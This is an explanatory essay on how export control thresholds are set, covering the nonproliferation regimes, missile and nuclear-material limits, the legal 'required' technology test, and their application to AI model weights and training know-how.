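# Setting Export Control Thresholds for AI Model Weights and Training Know-How

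## What export controls cover and what "sufficient" means

Export controls are laws that require a company or person to get a government licence before sending certain things abroad. They cover weapons, but most of the work concerns "dual-use" items, which are civilian products that a weapons programme could also use, such as machine tools, chemical reactors, computers and navigation equipment, along with the drawings and know-how behind them. The exporter applies for a licence, and officials look at the item, the buyer and the likely use before they approve, refuse or attach conditions. For some combinations of item and destination, officials start from a published presumption, often of refusal, which the applicant has to overcome.

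Any export control law needs a threshold, because officials could not license every pump that leaves a country, and a rule that covered only finished missiles would let a buyer import the parts. Officials therefore pick a level of performance, usually a number, and require a licence for whatever reaches it. Governments have done this for nuclear equipment for about half a century but have much less experience with AI models. The first US control on a model dates from January 2025, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett in *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025), and the government had disowned it by May.

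### The four regimes and national law

Most of the common lists come from four groups of governments, known as the multilateral regimes. None is based on a treaty or has inspectors or a court. The member governments make decisions by consensus, then apply the agreed lists through their own laws and customs officers.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India's nuclear test of 1974. It keeps one list of nuclear material and equipment, the "trigger list", and another of dual-use goods that a nuclear programme might want. The Australia Group, which Australia has chaired since 1985, covers precursor chemicals for chemical weapons, pathogens for biological weapons, and the plant for making both kinds of weapon. The Missile Technology Control Regime dates from 1987 and covers rockets, drones and their components. The Wassenaar Arrangement is the broadest, covering conventional arms and dual-use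 goods and technologies. It began in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, the committee through which Western states had coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (1999) already had the layout that national lists still follow, with general notes on technology and software followed by numbered categories of goods. Changes require consensus, so Russia, as a member of Wassenaar, can block a change to its list. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group of these four regimes.

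A regime's list does not bind exporters until a government writes it into law. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) marks each entry that comes from a regime with a code letter: A for the Australia Group, M for the missile regime, N or T for the two nuclear lists, and W for Wassenaar. According to its first pages, the document itself has no legal force. The controls get their legal force from the Export Control Order of 2008 and from an EU regulation that the UK kept as domestic law after leaving the Union.

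The equivalent US law for dual-use items is the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces. The regulations include a list of controlled items called the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code in which the first digit gives the category and the letter gives the type of item. In 3A090, an entry for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. Governments can also add entries that no regime has agreed to, as the US did with its control on AI models.

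### Goods, software, technology, and the ways a rule reaches them

Goods are physical objects, such as Nvidia's H200, a chip for AI data centres. Software means programs, such as the one that steers a high-precision machine tool. UK law describes a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or that someone can convert into executable form. Technology has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It is the information someone needs to develop, produce or use goods or software. A factory's process drawings for a chip are technology, and under US rules so is what an engineer explains aloud to a visitor. The UK definition gives blueprints, formulae, algorithms, tables, source code and manuals as examples, but is not limited to them. It also covers much of a product's life, since "development" runs from design research to pilot production and "use" includes installation,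 maintenance and repair. Many entries narrow this by covering only the technology "required" for the controlled performance, and "required" has its own strict definition.

Under a list control, an exporter needs a licence for any item that matches an entry on the list. A typical example is the BIS rule of 15 January 2026 on chips for China and Macau (Federal Register, 2026). It uses "total processing performance", a rating that combines a chip's speed with the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Officials now consider applications case by case for chips that rate below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, if the applicant meets certain conditions. Applications for other chips on the list still face a presumption of denial. An exporter can tell from a chip's data sheet whether it falls below both thresholds.

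A catch-all control applies to any item, listed or not, when the exporter knows of a forbidden end use or end user, or when the government has told the exporter of one. For example, an unlisted laboratory pump needs a licence if the seller knows that the buyer will use it to make missile propellant. The United States introduced these controls on its own, and the European Union and Australia followed in 1995, Japan in 1996 and Russia in 1998. In July 1998 the US government went further by publicly naming seven Russian organisations that Moscow was investigating for suspected weapons-related exports and requiring a licence to send them any item under US jurisdiction.

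Rules can combine the two methods. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) summarises a BIS rule of November 2026 that starts from listed chips and adds a test of what the exporter knows. An exporter needs a licence on learning that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is the combined rating of about 570 chips at the January limit of 21,000. Ignorance is a poor defence, because BIS expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers and to treat missing information as a warning sign.

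A list gives a clear answer but does not cover items just below its threshold, while a catch-all does not cover cases where the exporter is unaware of the risk.

Under US law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even if nothing leaves the country. This is called a deemed export. For example, if a chip company in California gives a newly hired engineer from India access to controlled production files, it has exported those files to India, and it needs a licence if sending them there would require one. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States. The idea is largely American, and EU law has no general equivalent. It matters a good deal for AI because the laboratories employ many foreign researchers and much of their know-how has never been written down.

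### Weights, recipes and compute

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing US agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence". The order, which the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the old one's statutory meaning and does not require agencies to rewrite earlier regulations. It also starts work on a new legal definition, but *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that only Congress can adopt one. The same control can therefore appear under two names. BIS issued a control on AI model weights in January 2025, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), which describes the rule that removed that control in November 2026, calls them "Super Intelligence (SI) model weights". "AI" stands for both terms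 here.

A modern AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very large table of numbers, called weights. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) describes them as numerical parameters that help determine the model's output for a given input. Training sets the weights, starting from more or less random values. The program makes a prediction about a piece of text, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many trillions of words, the weights encode what the model has learned. The program is ordinary by comparison, and the 2025 control did not necessarily cover it.

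Training compute is the total count of arithmetic operations in that process. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or a fragment of one:

*training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens*

Training a model with a trillion weights (10^12), all of them active in every calculation, on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, at roughly six operations per weight for each token. Running the finished model takes only about two operations per weight for each token, so a thousand-token answer takes about 2 × 10^15 operations. The training run uses as much arithmetic as 45 billion such answers.

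That ratio explains why theft of weights worries governments so much. At two bytes per number, the weights of this imaginary model take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the file and has the code and a few servers to run it has the same model as the company that paid for the training. The thief doesn't need the original data, the large cluster of chips, or an understanding of how the developer got the model to work.

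A training recipe comprises the choice and cleaning of data, the architecture, the settings, the order of the training stages, and the engineering practice that keeps thousands of chips working together for months. Someone who obtains all of it still needs chips, data, electricity and staff to make a model, and must complete the training run successfully. In weapons terms, the recipe is more like a set of production drawings, while the weights file is about as close to a warhead as information can get.

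The recipe may still be at least as valuable as the weights, because a capable developer can use it to build later models too. A stolen model improves only if its new owner trains it further. An export rule could reasonably treat the loss of the weights as more urgent and the loss of the recipe as having longer-lasting effects.

### Three standards that people confuse

Officials may apply any of three standards when they set a threshold on a control list, and much of the confusion in export control comes from switching between them.

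The loosest test is whether a technology *helps* a weapons programme, meaning the programme would go more slowly or cost more without it. Nearly everything an industrial economy sells would pass this test, including lorries and accounting software.

A stricter standard is sufficiency, the level of technology at which a programme can produce a working weapon of a given kind. The term goes back to the US Department of Defense's *The Militarily Critical Technologies List Part II* (1998), a reference work for licensing officials, which ties the "sufficient" level to an entry-level weapon. The level applies to each ingredient separately, and reaching it means only that the ingredient no longer holds the programme back. A country can have sufficient skill in bomb design but no bomb because it lacks plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which the Department judged to be the biggest obstacle for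 most countries.

The last standard is whether the technology preserves a *military lead*. A state that applies this superiority threshold withholds whatever its rivals would need to catch up, whether or not they could already build the weapon. The Department of Defense used it for conventional arms, and BIS appealed to it in its January 2026 chip rule, citing the need to maintain US "technological superiority".

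The standards can lead to very different controls on fast computers. A high-performance computer would help almost any nuclear programme, but the Department of Defense concluded that designers of a first-generation fission weapon would not need one, so withholding it does not stop them from building the bomb. Withholding the fastest computers may still be worthwhile to preserve a military lead, but that is a separate argument and leads to a different threshold. This superiority threshold changes whenever rivals' capabilities change, whereas the sufficiency threshold depends mostly on physics and chemistry, and a bomb design that worked in 1945 would work today.

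US policy on AI has drawn on both of the stricter standards. When BIS issued the 2025 rule, it cited chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance in its press release, as FedScoop reported in *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. These concerns are mainly about what a model enables someone to do, and a model well behind the best might be enough. A year later, the stated concern in the chip rule was American leadership. By that standard, a model or a chip matters because it is among the best, even if it brings nobody closer to a weapon. A single threshold is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes.

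A threshold can do harm by being too high or too low. One that is too low restricts ordinary trade. Plants that make certain pesticides or flame retardants could switch to making nerve agents, according to the Department of Defense, so a control on everything that helps to make nerve agents would require licences for much of the chemical industry. Nvidia objected similarly to the 2025 AI rule, which it said covered technology already in gaming PCs. Nvidia sells the chips and so had an interest in objecting, but BIS, under a new administration, came to a similar view, arguing that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, as Nextgov reported in *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Advice published by the US National Academies is to define a critical technology narrowly, so that controls don't cover commercial components, and to justify each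 restriction again periodically.

If the threshold is too high, exports can help others build the weapons that the controls are meant to stop. A government that withheld only what keeps its own forces ahead would allow exports of equipment for a crude fission bomb and would barely restrict chemical weapons technology. The Department of Defense estimated in 1998 that more than 100 countries could make simple chemical agents such as phosgene and sulphur mustard. Even a non-state group, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, killed people on the Tokyo subway with sarin.

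When ordinary industrial equipment is good enough to make a weapon, any threshold low enough to stop the weapon also restricts legitimate trade. Governments then have to rely on catch-all controls and on exporters who know their customers.

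## Deciding what a weapons programme needs

To set a sufficiency threshold, officials first decide what the weapon has to do, such as carry a nuclear warhead as far as a neighbouring capital. They then work back through the steps needed to build it and ask what equipment, materials and knowledge would be just good enough for each step.

### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

The main example of officials working this way is the 1998 volume of the Militarily Critical Technologies List. US law had required such a list since the Export Administration Act of 1979, and the Department of Defense maintained it with about 500 experts from the armed services, other agencies, industry and universities. For Part II, on weapons of mass destruction, the department formed six working groups, which covered nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, biological weapons, means of delivery, information systems,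 and the effects of nuclear explosions, such as radiation damage to electronics.

The groups worked from the viewpoint of a foreign government that wants such weapons. American practice was a poor guide because a newcomer might choose a cruder or cheaper route. The groups made no assumptions about that government's strategy or targets. They excluded weapons it might steal or receive complete from another country, because those cases don't involve a transfer of the technology to build them. The thresholds are a consensus of experts based on technical analysis and professional judgement, and another panel might have set some of them differently.

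The main column of the groups' tables is headed "Sufficient Technology Level". The Department of Defense defined this as the level "required for a proliferant to produce entry-level WMD", a proliferant being a country trying to acquire such weapons. That part of the definition is strict, but the definition also includes delivery systems and other hardware or software "useful in WMD development, integration or use", and almost any technology that helps could be called "useful". An official who relied on the column therefore had to check whether an entry gave the level needed for the weapon itself or the level needed to make supporting equipment that a programme would like to have but could do without.

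The neighbouring columns break each technology down into things a company might sell. They list critical materials, the software needed to produce or run the technology, and special equipment for testing, production and inspection. Equipment counts as special if the programme's capability would degrade over time without it. Another column cites existing export controls. A companion table gives the technical problems that shape each technology, its military uses, and any alternative technology that could accomplish the same step. These alternatives matter a great deal when setting a threshold, because if a programme can complete a step in three ways, controlling one of them may only lead it to use another.

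The groups also rated selected foreign countries in each field, with help from the intelligence agencies. Four diamonds meant a capability above the sufficient level, three a sufficient one, two some sophistication but not enough, and one a limited capability. The ratings covered what a country could make itself or acquire legally, so a country with a good smuggling network could be further along than its rating indicated. A blank might mean only that the groups lacked information.

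In Part I of the list, published in 1996, experts rated foreign countries against the superiority standard, so the same country could do badly in Part I and well in Part II. Four diamonds for intercontinental missiles in Part II meant that a country had more than it needed to build one, though its missiles could still be much worse than American ones.

An analysis that starts from what a weapons programme must be able to do rules out some technologies that sound indispensable. The Department of Defense expected a new nuclear state to deliver its first weapons by short-range missile or tactical aircraft, and judged that accuracy would seldom be a problem because the weapons are so destructive. The programme therefore doesn't need a guidance system as good as a modern conventional missile's. It doesn't need high-performance computers either, yet the United States continued to limit exports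 of them for years afterwards.

The answer also depends on which function of the weapon officials choose. The Department thought it relatively difficult to develop biological munitions with predictable effects, and less difficult to cause casualties indiscriminately. An army would probably want predictable effects, while a terrorist group might not care. The group would then need less technology, even though both are seeking what the law calls a biological weapon. Officials therefore cannot say how much technology is enough until they decide whom they are trying to stop.

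The Department intended the list to help officials judge whether a sale would give an adversary access to a technology, not to serve as a set of legal controls. Officials were to decide separately whether to approve the sale. Somebody has to reduce a judgement of this kind to numbers before it can become a rule that several governments will apply.

### 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

The Missile Technology Control Regime has the best-known numbers of this sort. In November 1982 President Reagan directed US agencies to hinder the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and talks began with the other six G7 countries. Richard Speier, who worked on the talks for the Pentagon, writes in a chapter for the United States Institute of Peace that the State Department's first draft left every export to case-by-case judgement. The Pentagon responded with a short list of items to refuse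 outright and defined the missiles to be controlled as unmanned systems, whatever their purpose, that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

The other governments accepted that list as the regime's focus within months, but the argument over how strictly to treat the items on it lasted until 1986. Speier's account may be hard on his opponents. Vann Van Diepen, who later led work on the regime at the State Department, warned in his foreword to Speier's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995) that Speier disliked that department.

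According to *Prepared Statement by Richard Speier Before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing* (Speier, 1997), the payload limit of 500 kilograms is the weight of a relatively unsophisticated nuclear warhead, and the range limit of 300 kilometres is the strategic distance in the most compact regions where a nuclear-armed missile might be used. *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997) explains that this mainly meant the Middle East. A Canadian government release, summarised in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994), added that 300 kilometres was a convenient and achievable figure for international controls. The payload limit therefore came from weapons engineering, while the range limit came partly from regional geography and partly from what negotiators thought they could get.

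Missiles above both limits, and their major parts such as engines and complete guidance systems, form Category I. Governments apply a strong presumption against exporting them, even for civilian use. Including civilian uses took about eighteen months to negotiate because several governments wanted looser rules for space rockets. They gave way because a space rocket can be turned into a long-range missile by changing its payload and guidance instructions. Category II covers less sensitive items, such as fuels and lesser components, and members have more discretion over exporting them, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) explains.

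Members may not export complete production facilities or complete production technology for Category I systems at all. Speier told the senators that it made no sense to create new suppliers of the most sensitive items. The same reasoning would justify a stricter rule for a complete AI training recipe than for a weights file, except that anyone who has a weights file, unlike a missile's buyer, can copy it and become a supplier too.

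The range and payload limits are linked, because a rocket that carries less flies further. A maker could fit a heavy warhead, advertise a range of 280 kilometres, and claim that the missile falls outside Category I. *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a chapter of a handbook to the regime's control list, therefore has officials assess what a missile can inherently do, which may differ a good deal from the maker's specification. Bowen gives the Soviet Scud-B a range of 280 kilometres, yet Speier counts Scuds as Category I. The two are consistent because a Scud's standard warhead weighs well over 500 kilograms, and the missile flies further with a lighter one. The rule of assessing inherent capability was written into South African law and is still in the introduction to the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024). Officials find it harder to apply to drones than to ballistic missiles.

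Critics soon argued that the threshold was too high. Chemical and biological warheads can be much lighter than a crude nuclear one, and Ozga noted that they fit on small rockets well below both limits. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed such warheads for several of its missiles. Spector (2018) recounts in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* that the members responded in 1992 and 1993 by keeping the two limits and adding further controls below them. Any missile that can reach 300 kilometres now needs a licence, whatever it carries, but without a presumption of refusal. The presumption does apply to a missile of any size if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends it for weapons of mass destruction.

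This is a reasonable reply, but it gives up some of the certainty of a numerical limit. The rule on intent works like a catch-all control, and its effectiveness depends on the quality of the exporting government's intelligence about the buyer. Simply lowering the limits would also have had a drawback, since regime members regularly sold smaller missile systems to countries outside the regime.

Others have complained that the limits are too low. Christopher Ford, a US Assistant Secretary of State, argued in the New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that a benchmark from the 1980s now covered drones that posed no nuclear delivery threat like the one the regime was meant to prevent. In July 2020 the US government began treating some slower Category I drones as Category II. Both complaints can be right, because two numbers only roughly indicate whether a system is suited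 to delivering a weapon of mass destruction. They exclude some small rockets that can deliver one and include some large drones that nobody would choose for the job.

The regime also leaves out manned aircraft, although the Department of Defense expected tactical aircraft to be one of the two likely ways of delivering a first bomb. According to Bowen, American officials explained in 1987 that missiles offered more speed and surprise, and that comparable controls were not feasible for an aircraft market that had existed for decades and was worth tens of billions of dollars a year. Aircraft therefore passed the sufficiency test but were left uncontrolled largely because it was too late to withhold them.

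### Significant quantities of nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, uses a threshold for nuclear material, the ingredient that most nuclear weapons programmes find hardest to obtain. The threshold, called a "significant quantity", is the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Both figures allow for material lost in processing and manufacture, so they are not the amounts in a finished weapon.

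Inspectors use the significant quantity to plan how large a loss they should be able to detect and how often they need to visit. It is not an export threshold, but the agency set it in the same way, by asking how much material would be enough for a first weapon.

Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in the 1990s that the figures were much too high, because a state with even modest design skill could build a bomb with less material. If they were right, a state could divert enough for a bomb and still stay below the amount that inspectors plan to detect. The usual reply is that the figures are a planning unit, based on a first attempt by a state with no experience and allowing for losses. They are not an estimate of the least material a bomb could need, and inspectors don't ignore smaller discrepancies.

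Defenders can also point out that a lower threshold would not make measurements more accurate. In a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent error in measuring the flow comes to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. This argument is good for very large plants but weaker for a store of sealed containers, where inspectors can count the items and could work to a stricter figure at modest cost.

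The missile limit and the significant quantity both assume a crude, "entry-level" first weapon, so they are most useful against inexperienced programmes. As a programme's designers improve, they can make a lighter warhead that uses less material and fits on a smaller missile.

### Five stages

All of these thresholds apply to one ingredient at a time, while a programme needs every ingredient. Suppose that a programme has five stages, that it must complete all of them, and that success at one has no bearing on success at another. If each stage has a 50% chance, the programme's chance is

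*0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%*

Now suppose that an import raises the chance of success at one of the five stages from 50% to 90%. The programme's overall chance of success becomes 0.9 × 0.5⁴, or about 6%. That is nearly double the original 3%, but the programme would still very probably fail. If similar help raises all five stages to 90%, the overall chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An official assessing only the first import could fairly call it a large relative gain or a small absolute one, and would need to know about the other four stages to decide which description matters.

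A strong programme with a 90% chance at every stage succeeds 59% of the time, and a control that cuts a single stage to 10% lowers that to about 7%. This is the argument for concentrating controls on plutonium and highly enriched uranium. A control achieves very little if the programme would complete that stage anyway.

The stages of a real programme are not independent, and assuming that they are can lead to large errors. The same money, managers and scientists serve every stage, so a programme that does well at one will probably do well at the others. Several stages often need the same hands-on skill too, which is hard to learn from documents. If half of all programmes are competent, with a 90% chance of success at each of five stages, and half are incompetent, with a 10% chance, the average chance at each stage is still 50%. But about 59% of the competent programmes and almost none of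 the incompetent ones succeed at all five, so the overall success rate is about 30%, compared with 3% if the stages were independent.

A team that fails at a stage can usually try again. With three independent attempts at 50% each, its chance of passing that stage is 87.5%, and its chance of passing five such stages is about 51%. A control may then work mainly by making each attempt slow or expensive, so that the programme can make fewer of them.

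The stages also affect each other directly. A lighter warhead makes the missile easier to build, so help with warhead design lowers the sufficient level for rockets. A single source of help may also serve the whole programme. An experienced weapons designer who changes employers brings knowledge of several stages, and a capable AI model might advise on all five. An AI uplift study that tests only one stage could therefore find that the chance of success at that stage rises from 50% to 90%, and estimate that the programme's overall chance rises by 3 percentage points. If the model helps as much at the other four stages, the true increase is closer to 56 points.

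## Writing the legal test: "required", "peculiarly responsible" and weaker standards

Experts can work out how good a missile or computer a weapons programme needs, but an exporter still has to know which technical drawings she may send. For goods, she compares a number on the data sheet with a number on the list. Drawings have no speed or range, so the law links them to the goods they help someone make, and a word or two usually sets how close that link must be. Most dual-use lists use the word "required", which covers less than most people would expect. Munitions and nuclear laws use looser words, and catch-all rules need no link to a listed item.

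### The General Technology Note

Wassenaar members set out the test in the General Technology Note, a few sentences at the front of their dual-use list. National lists follow the note closely, including the Australian government's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021* (2021) and, for one of its categories, India's Ministry of External Affairs' *SCOMET List 2025* (2025). The EU did not change its own general notes in its 2025 update, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

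The Wassenaar Arrangement's General Technology Note covers technology that is "required" for the "development", "production" or "use" of an item on the control list, so the item must be listed first. The control applies "according to the provisions in each Category", so in practice members also have to write a technology entry in the relevant category, such as electronics. Some of these entries cover development and production but not use.

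Technology that meets the test stays controlled "even when applicable to any uncontrolled item". Suppose a company develops a coating process that is required for a listed jet-engine blade, and later finds that the process also improves unlisted blades for power stations. The company would need a licence to send the process to a power-station company, although it could send the unlisted blades without one. The US version, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 774*, refers instead to products "controlled at a lower level".

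The note also exempts the minimum technology a buyer needs to install, operate, maintain or repair an item that is unlisted or already licensed, so the buyer of a licensed machine tool can also have its manual. Under BIS's narrow reading, this minimum never includes development or production technology, and it includes "use" technology only as far as the buyer needs it to run the product safely and efficiently.

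### From 399 to 400 megahertz

The UK government defines "required" technology as only the portion that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". The definition that the Bureau of Industry and Security applies is almost the same, but it also covers software and comes with an example. A product called X needs a licence if it runs at 400 megahertz (MHz) or faster. With production technologies A, B and C, a manufacturer can reach no more than 399 MHz. With A, B, C, D and E together, it can reach 400 MHz or more. Only D and E are "required", by simple subtraction:

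*{A, B, C, D, E} − {A, B, C} = {D, E}*

The test covers only the technology that takes a product past the control threshold, not all the knowledge needed to make the product. A newcomer who wants to make X needs all five technologies, but only D and E are controlled. If mastering A, B and C takes ten years and adding D and E takes one more, a seller who knows of no forbidden end use can hand over the first ten years' work without a licence under this entry.

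Drawing the line there makes sense because manufacturers of ordinary 399 MHz products use A, B and C every day, and a licence requirement would burden all of them. D and E are also what a country with a competent civilian industry lacks. The test therefore works best against a rival that is nearly as advanced, which was the usual worry when Western governments were trying to slow the Soviet bloc. It works less well against a beginner, for whom help with A may matter most.

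The example is simpler than many real cases because A, B and C clearly come before D and E. Suppose that A, B, D and E, without C, also give 399 MHz. A manufacturer with those four technologies needs C to reach the threshold, while a manufacturer with A, B and C needs D and E. Either C, D and E are all "required" or, if officials exclude every technology used in a combination that stops at 399 MHz, none of the five is. The regulations don't settle which reading is correct. A sensible official would probably look at which technologies the makers of ordinary products already have, but then the answer depends on the market as well as engineering.

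The technology covered by the test also changes with the threshold for the goods. If governments raise the limit on X to 500 MHz, and reaching that speed takes a further technology F, then D and E are no longer controlled unless another entry covers them. Officials don't have to rewrite the technology entry, but any mistake in the threshold for the goods carries over to the technology.

A performance figure makes the subtraction easy, but US law doesn't depend on one. In a note to the definition, BIS gives the example of an entry that controls military aircraft solely because they are specially designed for military use. Any technology peculiar to making an aircraft military is then "required", "regardless of significance", so a trivial military technique is controlled along with an important one. In effect, the exporter subtracts whatever technology also goes into a comparable civil aircraft.

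The test needs a listed item, so nobody could say which parts of an AI training method were "required" until a government listed a model or its weights. BIS first listed weights in January 2025.

### What "peculiarly responsible" means

This test depends almost entirely on the phrase "peculiarly responsible", which US regulations left undefined for years. BIS proposed a definition in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2015) because companies kept asking about it. Under the proposal, anything used to develop, produce or use an item would have counted as peculiarly responsible for its controlled performance unless it met one of four exceptions. One exception covered information identical to what manufacturers used for a product already in production, if that product was unlisted or under only the lightest controls.

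Under this proposal, A, B and C would first have come under control and then dropped out because the makers of the 399 MHz product use them. The result is the same as before, as long as somebody makes a 399 MHz product. If nobody does, and no other exception applies, all five technologies stay under control. For a new technology with no lesser civilian version, the proposal would have come close to controlling everything sufficient to make the product.

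The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to have dropped the idea of defining "peculiarly responsible". The law firm Steptoe's *BIS and DDTC Finalize Export Control Definitions* lists the definitions that the 2016 final rule added or revised, and the phrase is not among them. The separate definition of "specially designed" goods uses the same phrase and gives exporters some help. Under that definition, an item isn't covered just because it could perform the controlled function. BIS gives the example of a garage door opener, which sends a coded electrical signal that someone could use to set off explosives. It still falls outside the entry for detonation equipment because its range is short and its coding is simple. A device with a longer range, coding that resists interference and signals specific to blasting caps would fall inside, because it has a "direct and proximate causal relationship"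 to the controlled function.

### Six activities that make up "use"

"Production" starts when "development" ends and covers product engineering, manufacture, inspection, testing and quality assurance. The US definition of "use" lists six activities: operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing.

The "and" matters a great deal to universities. In March 2004 the Commerce Department's Inspector General recommended changing it to "or". A foreign student who learned only to operate a listed laboratory instrument could then have received "use" technology, and the university might have needed a deemed export licence. BIS received 311 comments on the Inspector General's proposals, many of them from universities, and rejected this one in *Revisions and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* (2006). BIS explained that all six activities must be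 present because together they would teach someone enough to copy or improve the item. It traced the rule to COCOM, whose members feared that the Eastern bloc would reverse-engineer Western machines.

This is close to a sufficiency test. Knowledge of how to use a machine needs no licence until there is enough of it to copy the machine. The rule is permissive because an engineer can learn five of the six activities without a licence, even when the sixth adds very little. The Inspector General worried about this kind of access, though commenters pointed out that the audit report had found no case of illegal transfer of "use" technology. Some companies said the change would hardly affect them because they already read the definition as if it said "or".

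BIS can also avoid this problem by naming particular activities, such as operation or repair, in an entry on the list. The entry then covers only those activities, and technology doesn't have to involve all six to be controlled. An official who thinks that operating a certain machine is sensitive enough by itself can write the entry to cover operation alone.

### Looser links in nuclear, missile and munitions law

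For nuclear materials, reactors and similar plant, the Australian government applies a separate note covering technology "directly associated with" the listed goods. This test doesn't require subtracting technology shared with lesser goods. If X were a reactor part, technology A would probably count as directly associated with it when supplied as part of the production package, even though makers of lesser parts also use A. The nuclear note also has fewer exemptions, since it doesn't exempt the minimum information needed for a patent application.

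The missile regime's annex also uses "directly associated", but national law can narrow this. Australia's general note applies the narrower term "required" to every technology control outside the nuclear category, including those on rockets.

The missile regime sets an even looser standard for goods. Several of its entries cover parts that are "usable in" a missile or "capable of" a function in one, and US regulations explain that a part need only be suitable for the purpose, not designed or modified for it. Any memory circuit built to military specifications is therefore "capable of" working in a guidance system. The garage door opener would have been much more likely to be controlled under this standard than under "peculiarly responsible".

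Munitions law covers weapons and the information behind them. In the United States, the State Department administers it under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The usual phrase is technical data "directly related to" a listed article, as in the Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2015). The law firm Akin Gump's *State and Commerce Seek Comments on Proposed Export Control Rules* (2015) noted that these regulations did not define "required" for technical data, and that the State Department was proposing to add a definition in line with the dual-use rules. The definitions Steptoe lists from the department's 2016 rule cover exports and releases, but not "required". A loose test does less damage to trade here than it would in electronics, because few weapons have a civilian version that shares most of their technology.

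The same goes for "sensitive nuclear technology", which Congress created as a category in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. It covers non-public information that is "important to" the design, construction, operation or maintenance of plants that enrich uranium, reprocess nuclear fuel or make heavy water. The Act sets no performance level for "important", and two engineers could easily disagree about whether a pump drawing qualifies. But the category is limited to three kinds of plant, all directly relevant to producing weapons material.

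"Necessary" is the broadest of these words. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the US dual-use rules, defines technology to include information "necessary" for the development, production or use of an item. BIS's regulations also define "technology" as "necessary" information, but they control only the part that is "required". The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, contrasts the statute's "necessary" with the regulations' "required", which leaves out the regulations' own use of "necessary". In the 400 MHz example, all five technologies are necessary and two are required. BIS could therefore probably write a new entry for A, B and C without new legislation, though it would have to defend the burden on makers of ordinary products. It would also have to name the item for which the technology is necessary, and Mayer Brown found no such item in the Commerce Department's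 June 2026 letter restricting models made by the AI developer Anthropic.

### Catch-all rules and support by US persons

A catch-all rule can cover even technology A if the exporter knows of a forbidden use. In the US rules, these uses include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and certain missiles, in the countries each rule covers. The item only has to help the programme, and the knowledge requirement limits the rule's scope.

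According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, "knowledge" includes both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. An exporter who strongly suspects a missile programme and avoids asking therefore takes a serious legal risk.

BIS can also supply the knowledge itself by telling a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular export needs a licence. Under section 744.22(b) of its regulations, it may do this for any item within its jurisdiction if it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern, including China and Russia. It doesn't need to have set a technical parameter beforehand.

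Under the EU's 2021 regulation, exporters need a licence once their national authority has told them of a forbidden use. An exporter who is aware of such a use without being told must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence.

An end-use rule can set a threshold for what the buyer is building. In October 2022 BIS introduced controls on items for supercomputers and chip factories in China. Its definition of a supercomputer starts at 100 petaflops (10^17 operations a second) at double precision within 41,600 cubic feet, which is enough room for 400 racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet. A chip that otherwise needs no licence may need one if it is for such a machine. The space limit leaves a gap, at least in theory, because a builder could spread the same racks over a larger hall.

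The United States also restricts what people do, even when no item within its jurisdiction changes hands. Section 744.6 of the regulations requires US persons to get a licence before they "support" nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes in the countries it covers, or certain foreign military intelligence bodies. Support includes carrying out a contract, service or job that the person knows may assist such a programme. The rule therefore covers an American engineer who advises a foreign missile programme from memory, using only that country's own drawings. The corresponding EU provision on technical assistance is narrower because it starts from assistance related to listed items.

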